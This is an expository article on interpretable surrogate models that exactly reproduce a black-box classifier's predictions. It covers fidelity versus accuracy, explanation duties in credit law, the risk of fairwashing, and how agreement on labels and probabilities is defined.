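# Interpretable surrogate models that match a classifier's predictions exactly

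## What a surrogate model is and what it means to match a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class label. For example, it might take a loan application and return "repay" or "default". Most classifiers compute a score or probability for each class and return the class with the highest one. Machine learning builds classifiers from labeled examples, and those that predict best are often hard for a person to follow. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums. Even with the full specification of either model, a person would struggle to trace why it labeled a particular application "default". Other classifiers are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret and only let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. People call both kinds black-box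 classifiers.

A surrogate is a second model, simple enough to read, trained or built to imitate the black box. Its target is the black box's output, including any mistakes, and the black box stays in use. Training a readable model on the original data is different because that model learns to predict the true label and replaces the black box. Burkart and Huber (2020) make this distinction formally in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*.

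Most surrogates only approximate their classifier. In a smaller line of research, the surrogate must provably give the same output as the classifier on every input.

### The readable forms

Researchers have no agreed test for when a model is readable. According to Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, researchers still broadly accept a few families of models as readable, provided the models have few parameters.

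A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each usually comparing one feature of the input with a threshold. The input follows the branches to a leaf, which gives its class label. A rule list is an ordered set of "if this, then that label" statements with a default at the end, and the first rule whose condition holds determines the label. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A logistic regression computes the same sum, z, then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

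Naive Bayes stores how common each class is and how likely each feature value is within each class. It assumes that the features are independent once the class is known, which is rarely true but keeps the model small. Together, the stored probabilities and this assumption define a joint distribution, a probability model of both the inputs and the class, whereas logistic regression gives only the probability of the class for a complete input.

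A surrogate must be small to be interpretable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a linear model with hundreds or thousands of weighted features doesn't help a reader, even though anyone can inspect each weight. The same is true of a tree with ten thousand leaves.

### The usual recipe

The standard way to make a surrogate is to collect a set of inputs, record the black box's output for each one, and fit a readable model to those outputs as if they were the true labels. In Burkart and Huber's notation, b is the black box, w is a candidate from some family of readable models, and S measures how far apart two outputs are. The surrogate is the w with the smallest average S(w(x), b(x)) over the chosen inputs x, a calculation that doesn't use the true labels.

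Training a surrogate is easier than ordinary learning in one respect, because the black box can label any input and so labelled examples are unlimited. In *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, Zhou and Hooker (2016) use a random forest this way and conclude that overfitting, which means learning the accidental patterns of a small sample, is not a concern. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split divides the remaining examples between two branches. Zhou and Hooker instead create new inputs at each node by adding random noise to real ones, and they use the forest to compute class probabilities for them. They stop when a statistical test indicates that another batch would lead to the same split, or when they reach a preset cap.

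Their method extends earlier work in psychiatry by Gibbons and colleagues (2013). Gibbons's group had a random forest that classified patients from an 82-question survey, and they trained a single decision tree on inputs that the forest had labelled. Patients only had to answer the questions along one path through the tree, 7 on average. The surrogate was meant to save patients' time as much as to explain the forest.

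The weakness of this recipe is that it compares the surrogate with the classifier only on chosen inputs. A questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no questions has about 1.07 billion possible answer sheets, so a surrogate that agrees with the classifier on 10,000 of them has been checked on roughly one in 100,000. Even if the classifier can label unlimited inputs, its labels are known only for the inputs somebody submits.

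### Accuracy, fidelity and exact agreement

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, defines accuracy as the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the extracted tree gives the same class as the neural network it came from, whether or not that class is correct.

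The invented example below has ten loan applicants, a classifier and a surrogate.

| Applicant | True outcome | Classifier | Surrogate | Do the models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repay | repay | repay | yes |
| 2 | default | default | default | yes |
| 3 | repay | default | repay | no |
| 4 | repay | repay | repay | yes |
| 5 | default | default | repay | no |
| 6 | default | default | default | yes |
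| 7 | default | repay | default | no |
| 8 | repay | repay | repay | yes |
| 9 | repay | repay | default | no |
| 10 | default | default | default | yes |

The classifier is wrong about applicants 3 and 7, and the surrogate is wrong about 5 and 9. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but they agree on only six of the ten applicants, so fidelity is 60%. To raise it to 100%, the surrogate would have to get applicants 5 and 9 right and copy the classifier's errors on 3 and 7. Its accuracy would still be 80%. When there are two classes, two models that each err on 20% of cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of cases.

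Craven and Shavlik's measurements provide a real example. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The neural network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the tree on 87.6%, a gap of three points. Fidelity was 85.7%, so the two models disagreed on about one example in seven. Since the task has two classes, exactly one model is right wherever they disagree. It follows that only the tree was wrong on 8.65% of examples, and only the network was wrong on 5.65%. The network's total error was 9.4%, so the tree repeated about 40% of the network's mistakes, and anyone who read the tree to find out where the network goes wrong would have missed most of them.

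Conformance, or exact agreement, means that the surrogate's output equals the classifier's on every input in a stated domain of agreement. That domain may be all possible inputs, a region of plausible ones or a finite dataset, and a claim of exact agreement means little unless it specifies which. A single input in the domain on which the outputs differ is a counterexample and refutes the claim. Even 100% fidelity in a table like the one above does not establish exact agreement beyond the applicants listed, because the two models might label an eleventh applicant differently. Exact agreement also depends on whether "output" means the label alone or the full list of class probabilities, since two models can return the same label with quite different confidence.

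### From extracted trees to exact ones

Craven and Shavlik described their task as producing a description that is comprehensible "yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". Read literally, this requires exact agreement, but their algorithm, TREPAN, was designed to approximate the network. It grew the tree by always expanding the leaf with the largest potential gain in fidelity, calculated as the share of inputs reaching that leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagreed. It considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split, and in the experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes to keep the tree legible. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that in some domains a tree might have to be very large to describe a network with high fidelity. On their four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. TREPAN used only the network's answers to queries,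 so the method would also work on other opaque classifiers.

In *Born Again Trees* (1996), Leo Breiman and Nong Shang studied the same problem for tree ensembles, classifiers that combine many decision trees. They used the ensemble to generate a new dataset and grew a single tree on it. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) credits them with pioneering single trees that match the performance of multiple-tree predictors, and in the next sentence describes those trees as approximating the ensemble's decision. Both descriptions are right, because "match" can refer to accuracy alone. The single tree came close to the ensemble's accuracy but wasn't guaranteed to make the same prediction on any given input.

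The idea then spread to neural networks under the names model compression (2006) and knowledge distillation, in which a large "teacher" network supplies the training targets for a smaller "student". Readability was mostly not the goal. *Born Again Neural Networks* reported students with consistently lower validation error than their teachers. That is useful for someone who wants a better model, but those students would fail as surrogates, because a model that is more accurate than its teacher must give different predictions on some inputs.

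By 2016 researchers had turned to explaining single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which builds a new surrogate for each input to be explained. For a text classifier, it deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each altered version, gives more weight to versions close to the original, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words. They tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The surrogate for one post showed a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. It put its weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

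A local surrogate of this kind holds only near the input it explains, and what counts as "near" is a choice. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six methods and found that they drew their sample inputs from very different regions, even when explaining the same prediction. For one prediction by a random forest, LIME and another method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations, and a practitioner would have had no principled way to choose between them.

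Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged giving up complete faithfulness, which in their view an explanation often cannot have unless it completely describes the model. Researchers working on exact surrogates, from about 2019 onward, accept that condition and look for complete descriptions that are also readable. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "empirical" if it agrees with the classifier at most on a finite set of instances, and "faithful" if it reproduces the classifier exactly over the feature space or a stated part of it. They class TREPAN, LIME and distillation as empirical. They link the demand for exactness to Cynthia Rudin's argument (2019) that an approximate surrogate adds a further layer of opacity and possible error to the classifier's own.

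### Where the word "conforms" comes from, and its synonyms

The term "conforms" comes from *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019), which defines a joint distribution P as conforming with a classifier F if P(c | x) = F(x) for all x, where c is the positive class. The paper describes this as the two models' classifications agreeing, but the equation is stricter because it makes the probabilities equal, and the labels then match as a result. The paper's main aim was to let a logistic regression handle missing inputs, which a conforming naive Bayes model can do, rather than to make the classifier readable. It covers explanation in a short case study at the end. It calls the search for the best conforming distribution "conformant learning". In the same spirit, a conformance constraint is a condition in the fitting problem that every admissible surrogate must meet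 so that it agrees with the classifier.

Conformal prediction is different from the conformance constraints used in data profiling. Conformal prediction produces sets of predictions with a coverage guarantee, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), while the constraints in *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (2020) measure how far a record departs from a dataset.

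Research on tree ensembles uses several terms for exact agreement. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal and Schiffer build a single tree equivalent to a whole ensemble and call it "faithful". In *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), Emine and colleagues prefer "functionally identical" and note that it means the same. In *PINE* (2026), Yajima and Matsui use "prediction equivalence". The last two papers prune ensembles, so the result is a smaller ensemble that may still be too big to read, but its predictions must equal the original's, as an exact surrogate's must.

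"Faithful" is used in more than one sense. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME's explanations "locally faithful" when they approximate the classifier well around one input, which is much weaker than Vidal and Schiffer's guarantee. An explanation is also called faithful when it correctly describes how a classifier reaches its outputs. This property, explanation faithfulness, is separate from fidelity and conformance, which compare only outputs. Two models can return the same label for every possible input but compute it in quite different ways.

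## Why equal accuracy is sometimes not enough

In the table of ten loan applicants, the surrogate was exactly as accurate as the classifier but would have treated four people differently. Vidal and Ferry observe that on many real tasks, several models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features or structures. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, and it means that accuracy alone can't justify choosing one model over another. Whether the differences matter depends on what the surrogate is for. People have given several reasons for insisting on agreement, and some of them don't require it on every possible input.

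### Reasons for the decision actually made

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the main reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out a main reason, even if the applicant would struggle to see how it relates to repaying a loan.

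The commentary otherwise requires little. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person, and either list complies.

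Two recent rounds of deregulation have left the duty in place. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two circulars about these notices, one of them on credit decisions by complex algorithms. In the Federal Register (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The circulars only interpreted the law. The later one, which Justia (2024) reproduces, drew its requirements from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists three main changes, which concern disparate impact (liability for practices that fall harder on one group, whatever the intent), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. The notice duty isn't among them. A lawsuit over the amendments is pending, and according to Consumer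 Finance Monitor the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, but its central issue is disparate impact.

European law takes a similar position. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because a layperson could not follow either. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

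So both rules require accurate reasons, but neither requires a surrogate. An exact surrogate would not guarantee compliance in the US, because it could use different features from the classifier and lead a lender to list factors that its system never scored.

An approximate surrogate can't explain a refusal to an applicant whom it would have approved. The lender can catch this by comparing the surrogate's label with the classifier's before sending the letter. It is harder to check a statement such as "You would have qualified with €200 less debt", because it is about an application that nobody submitted. Even if the surrogate agrees with the classifier on all past applicants, that doesn't show the statement is true. The lender would have to run the classifier on the altered application.

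### Rudin's argument, and a reply

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) makes a broader objection to inexact explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a surrogate agrees with the classifier on 90% of inputs, its explanation is wrong on the other 10%. Someone who doesn't know which inputs those are can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the classifier either. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that people should use a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

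The point about the 10% is too strong when the reader can also see the classifier's decision. An applicant who is refused but receives a surrogate's explanation of why the answer was yes can see that the two conflict. The disagreements mislead a reader who has only the surrogate and uses it to predict what the classifier will do with a new case, or to conclude that there is something the classifier never does.

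The other half of the argument depends on what "faithful" means. If it means giving the same output for every input, perfect fidelity is possible, because Vidal and Schiffer's born-again tree has it by construction. Rudin's conclusion then holds in one respect, since anyone with such a tree could run it in place of the forest without changing any decision. But someone still had to train the forest to find the function that the tree represents. Two representations of one function can also be useful for different things. The expressions x² − 5x + 6 and (x − 2)(x − 3) are equal for every x, but only the second makes it obvious that the value is zero at 2 and 3. Similarly, a tree lets a reader trace which answers lead to a refusal, and a joint distribution can supply a prediction when some inputs are missing.

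A surrogate that matches a classifier's predictions exactly may still use completely different features. Exact agreement is therefore not enough if "faithful" also covers how the classifier computes its answer, as it does for Rudin.

Some evidence suggests that a second representation helps in practice. In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim trained a random forest on electronic medical records to predict diabetes diagnoses. They extracted a decision tree from it and gave the tree to three physicians. While examining one branch, the physicians discovered an unexpected causal problem, which the researchers confirmed in the data.

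That tree was only approximate, which was enough for this purpose, because anyone who suspects a fault after reading a surrogate can check the classifier or the data. Bastani and colleagues also argue that if the experts find the tree's reasoning sound and the tree approximates the forest well, the forest can be used with some confidence that it is free of serious bias. This inference is much riskier, because the fault may lie among the inputs on which the tree and the forest disagree, where the experts would not see it.

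### Fairwashing

Someone with a motive can design a surrogate to hide a classifier's faults. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title to mean promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's scenario, a company runs an unfair classifier and faces an auditor or a group of complainants, called the suing group. The company responds with a readable surrogate that is fairer than the classifier.

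Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make the following sum small:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of the suing group on which the rule list and the classifier differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary surrogate fitting with a preference for short lists, and a higher β trades fidelity for the appearance of fairness. The researchers generated 50 rule lists for each setting, and a dishonest company could pick the most convenient one.

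They tested it on random forests trained on two datasets, US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and Florida criminal records for predicting reoffending. From the rule lists with at most half the forest's unfairness, they chose the one with the highest fidelity. On the census data, the gap between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058, with a fidelity of 90.8%. A tool that ranks features by influence placed sex second in the forest and last in the rule list. On the Florida data, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious.

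The results for individual complaints bear on the legal duties. For each complaint, the rule list had to agree with the forest only on the complainant's own case, while looking fair among similar people. In the census data, the forest had rejected 2,634 women whose neighbourhoods of similar people showed a gap above 0.05. With β at 0.9, the researchers found a rule list for every one of these women that confirmed the rejection and showed no gap. Comparing the two labels before sending the letter, as suggested above, would not have caught any of these lists, because their labels matched the forest's.

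Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with four datasets, four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. They set a ceiling on unfairness and looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity below it, rather than using a weighted sum, and tried 300 ceilings in each case. The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates with less than half the classifier's unfairness. The fidelity figures hold for every fairness measure, and the gaps are in the rate of positive predictions.

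| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the classifiers | Fidelity of the fairer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | ages 30–60 and others | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
| Reoffending (Florida) | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
| Credit card default (Taiwan) | women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

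Some of these figures are less alarming than they look, because the credit card classifiers had almost no gap to hide and high fidelity can be easy to achieve. For example, a surrogate that gives everybody the same label has no gap, and if the classifier gives 90% of people that label, the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. The comparison with unmanipulated surrogates of the same type is more troubling. Their fidelity was only slightly higher than that of the manipulated ones, so an auditor who looked at fidelity alone could hardly tell them apart.

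The 2019 experiments suggested that the manipulation might be detectable, because fidelity tended to drop slightly on people outside the suing group. In the larger study, the drop was usually too small to use for detection. Comparing the surrogate with a different classifier didn't expose the manipulation either. One surrogate built to match a neural network on the census data had a fidelity of 95%, and its fidelity to three other kinds of classifier was 94%, 95% and 93%.

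A surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates between two groups while disagreeing with the classifier on only a small share of people. Suppose women make up a third of applicants, and the classifier's approval rate for them is 13 percentage points lower than for men. A surrogate can close the gap by turning refusals into approvals for 13% of the women. That is 4.3% of all applicants, so its fidelity would be 95.7%. In general, hiding a gap G requires disagreement on only a share G × p of people, where p is the smaller group's share of the population. A short rule list usually can't limit its disagreements to just these people, which may be why the measured fidelities are lower.

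If the surrogate and the classifier give the same label to every person in a dataset, they score identically on all four fairness measures for that dataset, because the measures depend only on predictions, true outcomes and group membership. But somebody has to verify the agreement, and an auditor who can see the classifier's decisions for those people can calculate the classifier's fairness gap without a surrogate. Exact agreement matters most to someone who receives only the surrogate, and that person has to rely on a third party's check or on a proof.

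Even when a surrogate matches a classifier exactly, someone must also choose which explanation of a decision to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. It may be true of the bank's classifier both that a rejected applicant would have received the loan if they belonged to the other group and that they would have received it if their income were doubled. The bank can choose to tell the applicant only about the income.

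### When other things depend on the decisions

Agreement also matters when a smaller model replaces the original or stands in for it during tests. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui argue that changed predictions are especially harmful if they trigger further steps in a workflow, if robustness or fairness checks were built around the model, or if people have already received explanations and advice based on its decisions. They give this as a motivation and don't measure the harm. If a lender with 100,000 applications a year switched to a model with 98% fidelity, 2,000 decisions a year would change, though its accuracy might not.

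How much agreement is necessary depends on what must still hold after the surrogate replaces the classifier. Some disagreement is acceptable for a fairness audit on a fixed dataset. By the arithmetic above, if the smaller group is a third of the population, disagreement on 1% of people can shift the gap by at most three percentage points. A robustness check establishes that no small change to a given input alters the label, so a single disagreement anywhere in that input's neighbourhood invalidates the check, even at a point that matches no real customer. Small disagreements can also invalidate advice to applicants. Someone who pays off a debt because the lender promised approval has a fair complaint if the new model rejects them because its threshold is slightly different.

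Exact copies can also make verification easier. Yajima and Matsui point out that large tree ensembles are hard to verify. If a smaller model provably gives the same label as the ensemble everywhere in a region, an engineer can check the smaller model there, and the result also holds for the ensemble.

The consistency argument is strongest for classifiers that stay fixed for long periods, perhaps because approval is slow or expensive. Aïvodji and colleagues assume in their 2021 study that a deployed classifier gets frequent updates, and each update changes some individual decisions. A lender that accepts such changes every quarter can hardly insist that a surrogate change none. If a classifier is updated often, an exact surrogate would match it only until the next update, and then somebody would have to build and check a new one.

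### When copying the classifier is the wrong goal

If the classifier is faulty, an exact surrogate reproduces the fault. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. A faithful copy might help someone notice such a fault, but once they have noticed it, they should no longer want to preserve the network's predictions. The same applies to the causal problem that the physicians found in the diabetes data.

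Copying a classifier is also hard to justify if a readable model trained directly on the data does equally well. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 factors. A list of three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It came from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list for a chosen trade-off between errors and length. An exact surrogate for COMPAS would almost certainly be longer than three rules, and it would be no better at predicting arrests.

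Rudin holds that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. On Bastani and colleagues' medical records, however, the forest was significantly more accurate than decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models. Neither result shows how a readable model will perform on a new dataset, so it is sensible to train one and compare. Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed as well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

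An interpretable model can also replace a black box on only some cases. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) describes a hybrid in which a few rules classify the cases they cover and the black box classifies the rest. In a heart disease example, only patients who match none of three rules go to the black box. Training balances the number of errors against the number of rules and the share of cases they cover. When a rule applies, it correctly explains the prediction because it produced it, so no proof of agreement with the black box is needed. But the hybrid doesn't reproduce the original classifier, since a rule's prediction can differ from the black box's. Wang considers this a benefit if the rule is more often right.

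Replacing a classifier with an equally accurate interpretable model requires the power to change the model, which an outside auditor usually lacks. People whom the old model has already turned down also have a right to the reasons for that decision, and the new model's rules can't explain it.

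## How agreement is defined for labels, probabilities and many classes

A definition of agreement must specify which part of the classifier's output the surrogate has to match, and on which inputs. A lender that acts only on the labels "repay" and "default" can use a surrogate whose probabilities differ from the classifier's, but a lender that sets interest rates from the probability of default needs the probabilities to match.

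Suppose there are K classes. For an input x, the classifier gives class k the probability fₖ(x), and the surrogate gives it gₖ(x). Each model's probabilities sum to 1.

### Four levels of agreement

People commonly ask for one of four things, each of which must hold for every x in the domain of agreement:

- Same top label: argmaxₖ fₖ(x) = argmaxₖ gₖ(x), where argmaxₖ picks out the class with the largest value.
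- Same ranking of classes: fⱼ(x) > fₖ(x) exactly when gⱼ(x) > gₖ(x), for every pair of classes j and k.
- Probabilities within a tolerance ε: |fₖ(x) − gₖ(x)| ≤ ε for every k.
- Identical probabilities: fₖ(x) = gₖ(x) for every k.

Two models that give identical probabilities also rank the classes identically and predict the same top label. An identical ranking guarantees the same top label, because the top label is the class ranked first. With two classes, the top label also determines the ranking. With three or more, models can agree on the top label but rank the other classes differently, as with (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30).

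Agreement within a tolerance ε has no fixed place in this order. It limits the error in each probability but doesn't guarantee the same label. For example, (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) are within 0.01 of each other but have different top labels. The same label is guaranteed only where the classifier's top class leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, because the surrogate can lower the top probability and raise the runner-up's by up to ε each. Two lists can also rank the classes identically without being close. The lists (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) have the same ranking, but their top probabilities differ by 0.55.

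Tolerances also add up. If a surrogate is within 0.05 of the classifier and someone then simplifies it to a model within 0.05 of the surrogate, the simplified model may be 0.10 away from the classifier. With exact agreement there is no error to accumulate, so a method can reach an exact surrogate through a long chain of small transformations if each one leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Measuring the gap between probabilities

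Take a classifier that returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for some input and a surrogate that returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). They agree on the label and on the ranking, and no probability differs by more than 0.10. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes of fₖ ln(fₖ/gₖ):

0.50 ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.35) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.112 − 0.046 − 0.045 ≈ 0.02 nats

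The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is zero only when the two lists are identical. A divergence as small as 0.02 can still leave the two models on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If a clinic starts treatment whenever the leading diagnosis has a probability above 0.45, the classifier's 0.50 triggers treatment but the surrogate's 0.40 doesn't.

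Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any class's probability to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence. Here that limit is 0.102, barely above the actual difference of 0.10, so a divergence that seems negligible can still allow a difference of ten percentage points.

The divergence is an even worse guide to whether labels agree. If the classifier returns (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) and the surrogate returns (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), the divergence is only about 0.00025 nats, about 80 times smaller than in the clinic example, yet the labels differ. The divergence can also be infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class to which the classifier gives a positive probability. A decision tree may do this at a leaf whose training examples all belong to one class.

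Cross-entropy, the sum of −fₖ ln gₖ, equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is higher the more evenly those probabilities are spread. In the clinic example the entropy is 1.03 and the cross-entropy 1.05, so a perfect surrogate would score 1.03 rather than zero. Khosravi and colleagues use average cross-entropy to measure how closely their model keeps to a logistic regression's original predictions when some inputs are missing. With a fifth of the features missing, the score is 12.6 on a forest cover dataset and 69.1 on a DNA sequence dataset. These scores can't be used to judge which dataset has the closer match, because the lowest possible score differs between them, but they are useful for comparing methods on the same data.

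These measures are usually averages over many inputs. An average divergence of 0.02 could mean a small gap everywhere, or a perfect match on 99% of inputs and a divergence of 2 on the rest.

### Ties, thresholds and calibration

When two classes tie for first place, the top label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Ties are rare in logistic regression because they occur only on the boundary between classes, but in a forest whose trees vote they can cover whole regions of inputs, since 100 trees can split 50–50. A surrogate that breaks those ties differently from the forest is wrong throughout such a region, even if it reproduces every vote. Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, avoid the problem by ordering the classes in advance and giving every tie to whichever tied class comes first. If a classifier breaks ties at random, it can return different labels for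 the same input, and no fixed surrogate can match it there.

Rounding causes a similar difficulty. Two formulas that are equal on paper can give results that differ in the last digit on a computer. For example, standard floating-point arithmetic computes 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3. The difference matters only when a score falls exactly on a tie or a threshold, where it can change the predicted label. In practice, "identical probabilities" often means identical up to rounding, and anyone who claims this should specify how the models handle borderline cases.

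How much agreement a user needs depends on whether the decision threshold might change. If a lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.8 and will never change that threshold, "above 0.8" and "not above 0.8" are in effect the labels, and the surrogate need only match those. If the lender might later move the threshold, matching at the current one isn't enough, because wherever the two models' probabilities differ, they would lead to different decisions at some threshold between them. Agreement at every possible threshold is therefore equivalent to identical probabilities.

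A case between these extremes matters when someone ranks people rather than classes. Suppose a surrogate squares the classifier's odds of repayment, so that a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes about 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1). Every applicant keeps the same rank, so a bank that lends to the 100 safest applicants would pick the same people with either model. But a bank that lends to everyone above 0.9 would accept the applicant in this example only if it used the surrogate.

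Calibration differs from agreement because it compares a model with real outcomes, not with another model. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that 90% of the applicants to whom it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay. If only 75% of them repay, a surrogate with identical probabilities must still return 0.9. Correcting the figure would make the surrogate more useful for pricing loans, but it would then misrepresent the classifier.

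Calibration is not a substitute for agreement either. If 30% of applicants default, a model that gives every applicant a 30% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but it will disagree with almost any other calibrated model about individual applicants.

### Why K − 1 ratios are enough

Matching K probabilities sounds like K separate requirements, but one of them is redundant because the probabilities sum to 1. A convenient way to use this is to choose a reference class, numbered 0, and divide every other class's probability by its probability. That gives K − 1 ratios, rₖ = fₖ/f₀. They determine all the probabilities, provided f₀ isn't zero:

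f₀ = 1/(1 + the sum of the ratios), and fₖ = rₖ × f₀

Two models have identical probabilities exactly when their ratios of each class's probability to that of a reference class all match. With the third class as the reference, the classifier's probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) give the ratios 2.5 and 1.5. The sum of these ratios and 1 is 5, so the reference class has probability 1/5, and the other two have 2.5/5 and 1.5/5. The surrogate's probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) give different ratios, 1.6 and 1.4.

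The ratios are especially useful for models that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which extends logistic regression to many classes. Such a model computes a score sₖ(x) for each class and sets

fₖ(x) = e^(sₖ(x)) / (the sum of e^(sⱼ(x)) over all classes j)

Adding the same function h(x) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(h(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Dividing fₖ by f₀ removes the denominator and leaves e^(sₖ − s₀), so the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A surrogate has to reproduce those K − 1 differences, but its scores can be quite different from the classifier's.

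Khosravi and colleagues extend conformance beyond two classes by equating the K − 1 probability ratios rather than every class's probability directly. This gives simpler equations for the parameters of a naive Bayes surrogate.

A softmax model's weights can mislead readers, because adding the same number to every class's weight on a feature leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a surrogate has the classes "repay", "late" and "default", with weights on debt of 0, 1 and 3. Subtracting 2 from each gives −2, −1 and 1, and the same probabilities for every applicant. But a reader might conclude from the first set that debt has no bearing on "repay", and from the second that debt counts heavily against it. Only comparisons between classes have a fixed meaning. With either set, each extra unit of debt multiplies the odds of "default" against "repay" by e³, or about 20.

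Dividing all the scores by the same positive number changes the probabilities, unlike adding the same function to all of them. Practitioners use this method, called temperature scaling, to recalibrate overconfident classifiers. For example, halving the scores that produce probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) changes the probabilities to about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). The label and ranking always stay the same, so a surrogate fitted before such an adjustment keeps its label agreement but loses its probability agreement.

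For rare classes, comparing probabilities by their ratio is stricter than comparing them by their difference. If the classifier gives a rare disease a probability of 0.001 and the surrogate gives it 0.002, the two agree within a tolerance of 0.001, even though the surrogate's probability is twice the classifier's.

### One surrogate per class, or one for all

LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single input, explains one class at a time. For three classes it fits three surrogates, each of which predicts the probability of one class against the other two combined. Sokol and Flach argue in *LIMETREE* (2025) that this makes several classes hard to understand together. If the surrogate for class A returns 0.40, the other two classes might have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, which would make A the most likely class, or 0.55 and 0.05, which would not. Whenever A's probability is 0.5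 or less, its surrogate alone can't show which class is most likely.

Separate surrogates can also contradict each other. They might return 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C, which add up to 1.25. Because they are linear, they can return values below 0 or above 1. Each may also rely on different features, so the explanations for A and B may refer to different parts of an image.

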